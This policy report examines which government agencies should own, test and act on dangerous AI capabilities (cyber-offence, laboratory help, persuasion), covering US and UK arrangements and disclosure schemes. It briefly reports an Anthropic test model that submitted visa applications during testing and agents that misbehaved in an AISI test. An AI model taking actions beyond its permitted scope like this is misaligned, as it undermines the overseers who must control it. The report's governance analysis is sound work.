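Testers can confirm a gain in cyber capability within days, because a model either takes over the test network or fails. AISI's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. A persuasion survey could probably produce a first answer within weeks, since thousands of people can have a nine-minute chat at the same time, but checking whether the effect lasts a month takes at least that long. The laboratory trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication.

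The effect of persuasive models on an election may be visible only in aggregate, if at all. Nobody can rerun the election without chatbots, and the economy, the candidates and the news will also have changed voters' opinions. Researchers could estimate the effect better by randomly assigning some districts or groups of voters to a campaign that uses a chatbot, but a government could hardly run that experiment on its own electorate.

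Reports of real misuse can arrive sooner than trial results. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Such a report is evidence that people attempted dangerous work, but not of how much the model helped. Because these users were scientists, a trial of beginners also provides little evidence about them.

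Researchers could reduce the delay by using slow laboratory trials to calibrate quick written tests. If a trial included several models of different ability, they could work out which tests best predicted success in the laboratory, then use those tests to assess later models within days. They would need to renew the calibration, because a model that talks someone through a procedure over live video might help in ways that no written test captures.

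### Would biology tests reveal a step change in advance?

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2 concerns help with making new ones. Anthropic already treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November it released a new model in two forms, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

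The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted the method behind it. He quoted Anthropic's account of an exercise that gave people 16 hours to complete a demanding scientific task with the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for work done with Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no report in this or earlier exercises had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often exaggerated how new its ideas were.

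Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around these failures, and that the improvement will then be sudden. He wrote that he was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". He also wanted to know what score would have crossed the threshold.

An earlier critique, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, raised related concerns about the previous model. That model's evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, one unusually good or bad participant can change the result. Anthropic also had not asked outsiders to check its conclusion.

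Anthropic's approach lets experts judge a plan without anyone carrying it out, which is important when the plan is for a weapon. Low feasibility scores are also evidence that the model had not reached CB-2. The figures on time saved are weaker evidence of uplift, because they are estimates and opinions rather than comparisons with people who worked without the model. Such opinions can be wrong. In the laboratory trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that a model would have helped, while people who had one became less convinced that it did.

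Mowshowitz's doubt is reasonable because the tests measure how far a model falls short with today's tools. If poor judgement about novelty is the main obstacle, a better scaffold or a skilled partner might overcome it without any change to the model, and evaluators would have had little warning from the earlier score. Anthropic could partly address this doubt by publishing in advance which results would trigger CB-2. It could also repeat the exercise after release, with outside experts trying to fix the model's known weaknesses.

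### Refer early or late

An institute with a high score and no uplift study can tell an agency now, on weak evidence, or wait for a better study. The right choice depends partly on how long the study will take. Let p be the probability that the capability matters outside the test, C the cost of the agency's response, h the harm per month that the response would prevent if the danger is real, and T the length of the study in months. Waiting avoids an unnecessary response, which is worth (1 − p) × C on average, but allows p × h × T of harm in the meantime. The agency should act now if:

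p × h × T > (1 − p) × C

Suppose p is 30%, h is £1 million a month and the response costs £2 million. Waiting eight months for a laboratory trial would save £1.4 million on average but cost £2.4 million, so the agency should act without waiting. If a four-day cyber test could settle the same question, waiting would cost only about £40,000, so the agency should wait. It should also wait for the eight-month trial if the response would cost £20 million. These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the study is free and gives a clear answer, but the laboratory trial's answer was not clear. Still, the formula shows why an institute should often refer a biology finding on weaker evidence than a cyber finding, even though cyber results are easier to trust.

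The argument for waiting is that weak evidence can be badly misleading. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with access to models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. If an agency had restricted access to the models because of that forecast, it would have hindered legitimate biologists for much less benefit than it expected.

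A middle course is to use the two-stage rule for capability jumps, with a government-funded laboratory trial as the confirming test. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels?* proposes warning levels below the final thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for someone trying to make a weapon. It notes that companies already act before a model reaches a threshold, citing Anthropic, which added protections against CB-2 risks to its Mythos 5 generation while judging that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold.

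Whichever agency becomes responsible for persuasion should wait longer before restricting it. A government that limits political conversations because of a survey result could damage an election more than the chatbots would, and the governing party would have a stake in how the government used that power. An early referral is still worthwhile if it leads only to research and monitoring, because researchers need to recruit voters and record their opinions before a campaign starts.

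## Deciding which agency owns a new capability

Once testers have an important result, someone has to decide which agency should respond. The body that found the capability may not be the best owner, and nor may the one that understands it best. Governments usually choose in one of three ways.

- A law or formal order names the agency in advance. The agency can then hire for the work, and it cannot easily claim that the problem belongs to someone else. But the drafters have to describe the capability before anyone has seen it.
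- Each field has a lead agency, which takes whatever turns up there. Britain does this for emergencies, with the environment department leading on floods and the health department on pandemics. The lead agency already has experts and contacts, but some capabilities cross several fields or fit none.
- Officials hold a meeting when something happens. This suits a capability that nobody predicted, because they can look at what the model actually does. It also means arguing about ownership during the weeks when a response would do the most good.

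A lead agency works well when the new capability falls clearly within an established field. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards in early December 2026, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The NSA has protected the government's secret communications for decades, so it was already responsible for this subject.

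A government can combine these methods by using lead agencies by default and naming one official who must choose an owner within a few days when a finding falls outside every agency's field. Without that official, departments can easily agree that a problem is serious but each expect another to deal with it.

### How the US divided up biotechnology

The United States had a similar problem in the 1980s, when companies began to sell products made by moving genes between organisms. The same technique could produce a medicine, a crop or a microbe that killed insects, and no agency regulated all three. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and agencies. It assigned food and medicines to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), plants and anything that might damage crops to the Department of Agriculture, and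 pesticides and many engineered microbes to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Some products needed review by more than one agency. When a company engineered maize to make its own insecticide, the Department of Agriculture reviewed the plant, the EPA the insecticide and the FDA the food. Under the framework, such cases had a lead agency, and the others were to co-ordinate their reviews with it.

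Responsibility for mosquitoes engineered by the British company Oxitec moved from the FDA to the EPA. The mosquitoes' offspring die young, so releasing them would shrink the wild population. The FDA reviewed them first because it considered the added DNA an animal drug, and in August 2016 it cleared the way for a trial in Florida. In October 2017 it issued guidance that moved such mosquitoes to the EPA if the maker intended them to reduce the mosquito population, as a pesticide does. The FDA would still regulate mosquitoes intended to prevent disease in people. The EPA approved a trial of a newer Oxitec mosquito in 2020, and the company began releasing it in the Florida Keys in 2021.

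The handover explains only part of that five-year gap, because Oxitec also switched to a new strain and some residents opposed the trial. The outcome was still fairly good, because both agencies had legal powers over the product and staff who could assess it, and the company could not sell the mosquito in the meantime. An AI company, by contrast, can release a model while agencies are still discussing which of them should regulate it.

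The framework also left gaps when the technology changed. The Department of Agriculture's authority over engineered plants depended largely on whether they might be plant pests. Most early engineered plants met that test because developers used DNA from a bacterium that infects plants. In 2016 the department told the creator of a mushroom edited to resist browning that it did not need to regulate the mushroom, which contained no such DNA. The mushroom was probably harmless, but the department lost authority over it because of a change in laboratory method that had little to do with risk.

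Biotechnology is therefore an encouraging precedent for dividing work among agencies, though its experience of dividing that work by intended use is discouraging. Oxitec could state what its mosquito was for, but the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't do the same, so AI agencies need to divide the work by what a model can do.

### Executive Order 14409

The main American attempt to decide which agency owns a new capability is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. He had nearly signed a version in May, but the White House called off the signing ceremony after a few last-minute calls, having already invited the leaders of five AI companies (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). The president was reportedly worried that the order would hold American companies back against Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New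 Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive change in the signed version, a cut in the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

The order, which the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out in full, gives out these tasks:

| Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
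| Give priority to defending national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Give priority to defending military systems | Defence department | 2 July |
| Issue directives to protect civilian federal systems, and help others get AI tools for defence | Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearing house for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for finding flaws with AI | White House budget office | 2 July |
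| Widen the hiring of cyber specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Build a classified cyber benchmark and a voluntary access scheme | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

The clearing house is to co-ordinate the search for flaws, check that they are real, and decide which fixes to distribute first. The Treasury is an unusual choice to lead this work, though it is already the lead agency for bank security. It must consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cyber policy. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join if they wish. CISA's task includes helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools, possibly including the most capable models.

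The benchmark is a set of secret tests of how good a model is at advanced cyber operations. The three agencies also set a threshold on it, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, others in the defence department. Developers can ask whether a model they are still building would qualify. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, to receive the model early.

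The 30 days of government access come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, as the legal journal Just Security pointed out. Many people misread them as the 30 days before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks on 31 March, the government could have it from 1 March, but the public release might come in April, a year later or never. Just Security also noted that the order does not explain what happens to the government's access when the 30 days end.

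The order says that its section on models does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new ones. A developer that does not take part therefore breaks no rule, and the NSA can judge its model only from whatever access it can get elsewhere. Davis Wright Tremaine questioned whether officials might use early access to extract concessions anyway. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a proposed licensing law as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's existing approach.

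The order is more specific about who decides that a model is dangerous than about who should restrain it. CISA can order civilian agencies to fix their systems, and prosecutors can pursue hackers, but the order gives no agency the power to delay a model's release. This arrangement may be enough when the best response is to fix software quickly, but it is poorly suited to a dangerous capability that has no fix.

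The order covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was no better at hacking than its predecessor but could talk a beginner through growing a dangerous virus might not pass the threshold, and the order would give nobody a reason to look at it. The government's broader testing centre, CAISSI (called CAISI when Trump signed the order), sits inside NIST, which has only a consulting role in building the benchmark and access scheme. The order does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about a particular model. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless expected the centre to play a meaningful part because so much of the government's expertise is there.

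### The division of labour in 2024

An earlier arrangement covered more fields. The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) made the testing centre at NIST the main point of contact for AI developers and divided the specialist work among other agencies. The NSA was to run classified tests of cyber capabilities. The energy department, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was to test for nuclear and radiological risks. The energy and homeland security departments and the NIST centre were to jointly plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

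Developers had one office to contact, and most of the dangerous fields had someone responsible for testing. Responsibility was less settled in biology, where three bodies shared the planning and the memorandum left more of the work for later. The memorandum also mostly assigned testing, so an agency that found a dangerous biological capability would still have had to work out who could act on it.

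The NSA's cyber testing therefore predates the 2026 order. The important changes are that the NSA's director now decides which models count and that NIST is no longer central to the arrangement. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes how Trump's national security memorandum on AI, NSPM-11, replaced Biden's. A president can quickly assign a capability to an agency by memorandum, but the next president can reverse that decision just as quickly. An agency that expects a reversal has less reason to build a permanent team.

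### What followed the order

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A White House official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details of the framework, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Later that month, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote that the administration had declined to publish the framework. Hospital and power station operators had no public document to consult on how to become a trusted partner.

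*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that at the end of August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part. Wide access would make it harder for a dangerous model to go unnoticed. But without a list of participants, outsiders cannot tell whether the scheme covers the whole industry or only a few companies.

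On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the Office of Personnel Management. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the vice president and the Treasury secretary would also be members. None of the four leaders is from CISA or the Commerce Department, which contains CAISSI.

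The force has no statutory authority, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). It is closer to a standing version of the ad hoc meeting, with people senior enough to settle a dispute between departments, so it could be a good place to assign owners. For example, it could tell the health department to take responsibility for a biological finding, and the department would find it hard to refuse.

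So far the Super Intelligence Force has mostly commissioned work. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) described the force's first case, an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force responded by warning companies not to delay reporting such incidents.

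In the visa case, no existing scheme obviously covered a model that files government forms during a test, so it made sense for a body of senior officials to take it on. But four busy officials cannot personally deal with every odd thing a model does, and the next case will be easier only if they decide which agency should handle that kind of problem.

The latest development, in early December, gives the companies more work. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce plans for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.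 An auditor may well notice a new capability, but these deadlines do not determine which agency should be told.

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the companies to go further and form a self-regulatory organisation, like the one American stockbrokers use to supervise one another. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he warns that nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and judge their own results. He wants a national laboratory or federally funded research centre to raise national security concerns, and a civil society body to raise concerns about harms to the public. This arrangement might improve the tests, but the government would still have to decide who acts on a bad result, and an industry body would have an interest in that decision.

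Congress is considering three bills that would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating models and the power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Any of them would make one agency responsible for the model itself, but other agencies would still have to deal with its effects on hospitals, laboratories and voters.

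Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. If the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February still held, cyber time horizons would grow about 14-fold in those 18 months. That is a reason to pass such a law soon and to define the regulator's remit broadly. The delay also means the executive branch will have to rely on its existing arrangements for a while, even if a bill passes.

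### Should the NSA set the standard and apply it?

Under the order, the NSA helps write the test and set the pass mark, then decides whether a model has passed. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that this concentrates authority with no outside validation. If the benchmark has a fault like those that affected public cyber tests in 2026, few people outside the agency could find it. Liu also objects that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can check whether the government chose them properly.

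The process is not concentrated entirely in the NSA, because Treasury and CISA share the work on the benchmark and the NSA's director has to consult other officials before deciding. But those officials can't veto the decision, and CISA in particular has lost many of the people who could challenge the NSA on a technical point.

The NSA also has its own interests, because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. It may want a powerful hacking model for its own use, and a low threshold would bring it more models. It might also hesitate to warn the public about a type of attack it finds useful. There is no evidence that either concern has affected a decision, but the procedure is secret, so there probably wouldn't be any.

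Liu proposes that the defence department appoint federally funded research centres, non-profits that work mainly for the government, as outside assessors. Her candidates are a MITRE centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' computing centre, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check a cloud computing service for federal use. She also proposes that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

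The research centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and defence contracts, so they could start fairly quickly. They do not depend on AI companies for money, which makes them more independent than an auditor that the developer hires. They are less independent of the government, because all four work for the defence department, which includes the NSA, and the NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. An assessor outside the department, such as one of the energy department's laboratories, would be a better check on the NSA. If the extra review took two weeks, it would also use up nearly half of the 30 days.

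The government has good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model on them. Publishing a realistic benchmark might expose unfixed software flaws or reveal which attacks the government finds hard to stop. A hostile state could even learn from the threshold roughly what American agencies regard as dangerous. Companies may also share an unfinished model more readily if they trust the government not to publish embarrassing results.

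The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish the types of skill it tests, the criteria for trusted partners, the number of models it has assessed and how many passed the threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that secret thresholds let the government widen or narrow its review without public notice. Publishing the counts every year would reveal a large change, though not the reason for it. Assessors with security clearance could check the parts that stay secret.

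The people who need to act on a new capability need to know more about it than the public does. A water regulator that has no staff with security clearances may never learn that a new model has passed the threshold, even if pumping stations in its region are a likely target. The order allows the government to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and infrastructure operators are supposed to benefit through early access. But the order does not require anyone to warn the agencies that oversee those operators.

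### Who owns the three capabilities

The table below applies these arrangements to cyber-offence, help with laboratory protocols, and persuasion. "See" means a body can access a model or information about it, "test" means it is responsible for measuring the capability, and "act" means it can require somebody to do something.

| Capability | Place | Who can see it | Who can test it | Who can act |
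|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | UK | AISI, if developers agree | AISI, with help from the NCSC | Police and sector regulators |
| Cyber-offence | US | NSA and CAISSI, if developers agree | NSA and CAISSI | CISA for civilian federal systems; prosecutors for crimes |
| Cyber-offence | EU | AI Office, by law | AI Office | AI Office over developers; national authorities over operators |
| Laboratory help | UK | AISI, if developers agree | AISI, with defence scientists | Health and Safety Executive and Home Office over laboratories |
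| Laboratory help | US | CAISSI, if developers agree | CAISSI | Health and agriculture agencies over laboratories with listed pathogens |
| Laboratory help | EU | AI Office, by law | AI Office | AI Office over developers; national authorities over laboratories |
| Persuasion | UK | AISI, if developers agree | AISI | Nobody for the capability as a whole |
| Persuasion | US | CAISSI, if developers agree | Nobody with a clear instruction | Nobody for the capability as a whole |
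| Persuasion | EU | AI Office, by law | AI Office | AI Office over developers |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces EU rules on general-purpose models. It appears in every EU row because those rules apply to the model and its developer, whatever the sector. Legally, this settles much of the question of which agency is responsible for a new capability. But the office may not have enough skilled people to test a model quickly, even though it has the legal power to do so, and it cannot tell a hospital to update its computers.

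For cyber-offence, all three places have a body in every column, and the main difficulty is passing findings from one body to the next. The bodies that act can also do useful work without changing the model, by making operators fix their software. British and American arrangements are weakest where a regulator would need to restrict the developer.

Laboratory help is less well covered than the table suggests. The British and American bodies in the last column regulate laboratories that hold dangerous organisms, but someone who orders DNA and works in a garage may escape their notice until the police hear of it. The company that sells the DNA, or the model itself, may be the best place to stop that person, so the agency that owns a biological finding would need influence over both. If a government had to name one owner quickly, its health department would be a reasonable choice, because it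 would have to deal with any outbreak. It would need defence scientists to interpret the test results, since few health officials know much about weapons.

Some findings will concern two agencies. For example, a coding agent that rebuilds a restricted biological tool uses a software skill to create a biological danger, so a cyber agency might notice it but a health agency would need to act. The 1986 framework has a useful rule for such cases, which is that one agency leads and the others must contribute. For AI, the lead should normally be the agency that would handle the harm, whichever skill the model used.

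### Persuasion, a capability without an owner

If AISI tested a new model next spring, it might find that the model moves political opinions by 24 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as far as the best ordinary model in AISI's published experiments. AISI has a team that can measure this and would probably understand the result well, but AISI would then have to find an agency to send the result to.

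Ofcom is the obvious candidate to regulate a very persuasive model, but a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit the Online Safety Act well. The Information Commissioner's Office can act if the model uses personal data to persuade people, but it may hardly need any, since personal targeting added little in the published experiments. The Electoral Commission regulates campaign money, but a campaign could run a small, persuasive model on a laptop for almost nothing. The police could investigate if a foreign state was behind the campaign, but a domestic campaign would generally be free to persuade people. The culture department took over disinformation policy when Burnham reorganised the ministries in July 2026, but the model's claims might be mostly true.

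Each of these bodies could correctly reply that the matter was outside its legal remit. AISI could publish the finding, and newspapers would no doubt report it. Several organisations would then know about the problem, but since none of them owns it, none would have a duty to decide whether 24 points was too much, pay for a study of real voters, or advise the parties before the next election.

In the United States the process might stop earlier, because CAISSI has no clear instruction to run the test. The Super Intelligence Force's risk report covers three subjects, none of which is persuasion. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue businesses that deceive consumers, and its chairman helps lead the force, but political persuasion is mostly outside the commission's work. The government also reduced its capacity to deal with foreign influence in 2025, when it disbanded an FBI task force on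 the subject and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation.

Leaving persuasion to the companies would probably not fill the gap. Nguyen predicts that, on their own, they would concentrate on whether AI can develop itself, its cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, and whether people can control it. His proposal for a civil society representative is partly meant to cover other harms. A body with such a representative could add persuasion to the list of tests, but it would have no power to act on the results.

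EU rules do treat harmful manipulation as one of the risks that developers of the most capable models must assess, so a European official with the same 24-point result would know that it belonged to the AI Office. It is much less clear what the office should do with it. Blocking a model because it is good at political argument would be extraordinary, and it could be hard to tell whether a chatbot is harmfully manipulative or simply well informed.

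This difficulty is also the best argument for making no agency responsible. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and the US constitution strongly protects speech. A minister with power over persuasive chatbots could use it against opponents, and even an honest minister would have trouble convincing opponents that this wasn't happening. On this view, it is safer to leave the subject to researchers, journalists and voters.

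The objection is strong against giving an agency power to restrict the arguments chatbots produce, but much weaker against making a body responsible for monitoring them. That body could commission tests, use the same agreed measure at each election, publish the results and warn all parties at the same time, without any authority over a model's output. In Britain the Electoral Commission would be a sensible choice because it is independent of ministers and already deals with every party. It would need a few people who understand the experiments, a formal right to AISI's results, and a duty to publish its response before the campaign begins.

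## Passing a finding from one agency to another

Even when an agency is responsible for a capability, the people who discover it usually work somewhere else. A referral passes their finding to the agency that can act on it. Referrals can fail even if everyone involved is competent and willing, because testers tend to write for other testers. A hospital regulator, for example, may not know what to do with a success rate on a simulated network.

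### What a usable referral contains

A good referral has seven parts. The table gives an example of each, written as if AISI were telling the NCSC about GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that AISI tested on its Zero Energy network in November 2026. The test results are real, but the judgements and the rest of the wording are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The capability | The model can take over a well-secured company network that has no deliberately planted way in |
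| The evidence | It succeeded in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Safeguards were off, no security staff were watching, and a router mistake helped the model |
| Confidence | Almost certain that this is a real gain; a realistic possibility that the model would beat a network with alert staff |
| Who could be harmed | Organisations with similar networks, above all those that run essential services |
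| Who could defend | The NCSC, the regulators for energy, water and health, and the makers of the software on the network |
| What the NCSC may share | The result and the advice, with any regulator; the logs of the attack, with nobody |
| Date for reply | Within three working days, because OpenAI will launch the model soon |

Testers are likely to do the first two parts well, since that is their job, but the last two are easier to forget. A recipient who doesn't know what they may share will probably share nothing, and one without a deadline for replying can put the message off.

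### Two channels in use

The main American channel is TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. This taskforce began in November 2024 with the NIST testing centre, now CAISSI, in the chair. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its other founding members were:

- the defence department, including the NSA
- the energy department and ten of its national laboratories
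- the homeland security department, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency.

More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. They test models for risks in nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. They also lend one another experts and equipment, and assess risks together.

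The main advantage of TRAINS is that an agency can help design the test whose result it may have to act on. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists Department of Energy laboratories among the members. These include Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. Their scientists can judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct without explaining the secret reasons to everyone else. TRAINS has also outlasted the Biden memorandum it was meant to carry out, so working relationships may survive a change of president better than formal assignments do.

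The group NIST describes tests and assesses, but its members have no stated duty to act on a result or reply by a deadline. NIST doesn't list persuasion among the group's fields. The group would have to find some other way to pass on a finding about persuading voters, or one that a state water regulator needed.

The British channel, between AISI and the NCSC, is narrower. The NCSC helped review the design of Zero Energy, so its staff knew what the test measured before any results arrived. The two bodies also publish in sequence. After AISI reported in August 2026 that agents had misbehaved during one of its tests, the NCSC published advice on managing the cyber risks of AI agents, according to the accountancy body ICAEW. The NCSC's warning about a "major step change" similarly accompanied the Zero Energy results.

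It is sensible for AISI to explain what a model did and for the NCSC to advise companies, because a company's IT manager is more likely to follow the NCSC, which has been giving such advice for years. AISI's report on the August case refers readers to the NCSC's guidance and free Early Warning service. The arrangement works because Britain has an obvious adviser on cyber-offence, but AISI has no comparable partner for persuasion.

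### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

Neither channel is much use to an outsider. A university researcher who elicits a dangerous capability from a public model may not know whom to tell, and may post the finding online instead.

Software security had the same problem and largely solved it with coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, or tells a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which finds the right people to tell. The maker normally gets time to prepare a fix before anyone publishes the details.

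O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted this process for AI after interviewing 66 experts. A dual-use capability is one that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders. Their process for the United States works like this:

1. A finder discovers the capability. This could be a developer's own tester, a contractor, a government institute or an independent researcher.
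2. The finder reports it to a clearing house on a standard form. Developers of the most capable models would have to report, while others could volunteer, and the law would protect whistleblowers.
3. The clearing house carries out triage, which means checking what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest copying a scheme that CISA uses for software flaws, which sorts them by the response they need, from "track" to "act".
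4. Serious reports go to a working group of defenders, whose lead agency the president or Congress has chosen in advance. The health department would lead on biological weapons and CISA on cyber-offence. Every member gets the report at once and knows who else has it.
5. The defenders check the finding and respond. If hundreds of lives could be at stake, the president and the National Security Council take over.

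The form would identify the developer and the model, describe all the relevant tests and their results, and state the developer's plans for reducing the danger and how much computing power went into training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a rival or a spy would want.

A software maker can usually remove a flaw from its program, but an AI developer that restricts its own model cannot stop others from building one with the same capability. Secrecy therefore only gives defenders more time. O'Brien and colleagues say the process works only while attackers are unaware of the capability or cannot get a model that has it. In their cyber example, agencies use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so a hostile state that gets a similar model a year later achieves little with it. AISI's more recent estimate that open models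 trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months suggests that real defenders would have to work faster.

Every extra office is also another place for a finding to get stuck. Suppose a finding must go from a researcher to a company, then to the clearing house, a lead agency and finally the operators of power stations. If each of the four hand-offs has an 80% chance of happening in time, only 41% of findings will reach the operators in time. O'Brien and colleagues sensibly want direct contact to continue alongside the clearing house, so a company that knows the right person at the health department should still call that person.

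On paper, the plan solves the problem of capabilities that no agency owns. The clearing house would handle any such capability, such as a model's ability to act on its own, until a more suitable agency was found. A group led by CISA would handle persuasion, with help from the election and consumer protection authorities, an FBI task force and a State Department centre. The task force and the centre have since closed, so a list of responsible bodies needs regular updating.

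### Where to put it

O'Brien and colleagues listed four possible hosts for the clearing house without choosing one: the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology; the NIST testing centre; CISA; and a small technology office in the energy department. In a shorter memo that same month, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, three of the group (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) chose the Bureau of Industry and Security.

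Their main reason was that the bureau already received reports on dangerous capabilities under an executive order from President Biden. It also understood AI hardware from its work on exports, and it knew the companies that supply computing power. They estimated that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. Five to ten companies testing six kinds of danger every quarter would send 120 to 240 reports a year, so the lower half of that range looks realistic.

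President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main reason for choosing the bureau. Companies might also speak more freely to NIST, because it is not a regulator. NIST's CAISI now chairs TRAINS and has agreements with the leading developers, so it would be the more natural choice today. The clearing house that the Treasury set up in 2026 is for software flaws, so it does not fill this gap.

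### Reporting the steps before the danger

A clearing house may learn of a dangerous capability too late if developers report it only once a model has it. Pistillo and Stix (2024) argue in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that developers should also report precursor capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Both work for Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour.

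They would arrange these skills in zones leading up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer whose tests revealed a precursor would report it immediately, before releasing the model, to a testing institute such as AISI. The institute would protect the information more strictly as the model approached the red line, and would warn its counterparts abroad if their security was good enough.

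Pistillo and Stix argue, in part, that existing disclosures come late. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its safety scorecard until August, and none of the voluntary codes they reviewed required companies to share capability findings before release.

AISI's test of a 32-step network attack shows how a precursor report might have helped. Claude Opus 4.6 was already completing half of the steps on average before Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all. If the halfway point had been a zone boundary, the NCSC could have received a formal warning a couple of months before any model finished the attack.

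Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines precursors as "but for" skills, without which the dangerous action would be impossible. The absence of a precursor is therefore more informative than its presence. A model that cannot navigate a single computer will not take over a network, but a model that writes excellent laboratory protocols may still be little help to a beginner, as Active Site's trial suggested. Precursor reports are a good reason to run an extra test or send a private warning, but not to do anything expensive.

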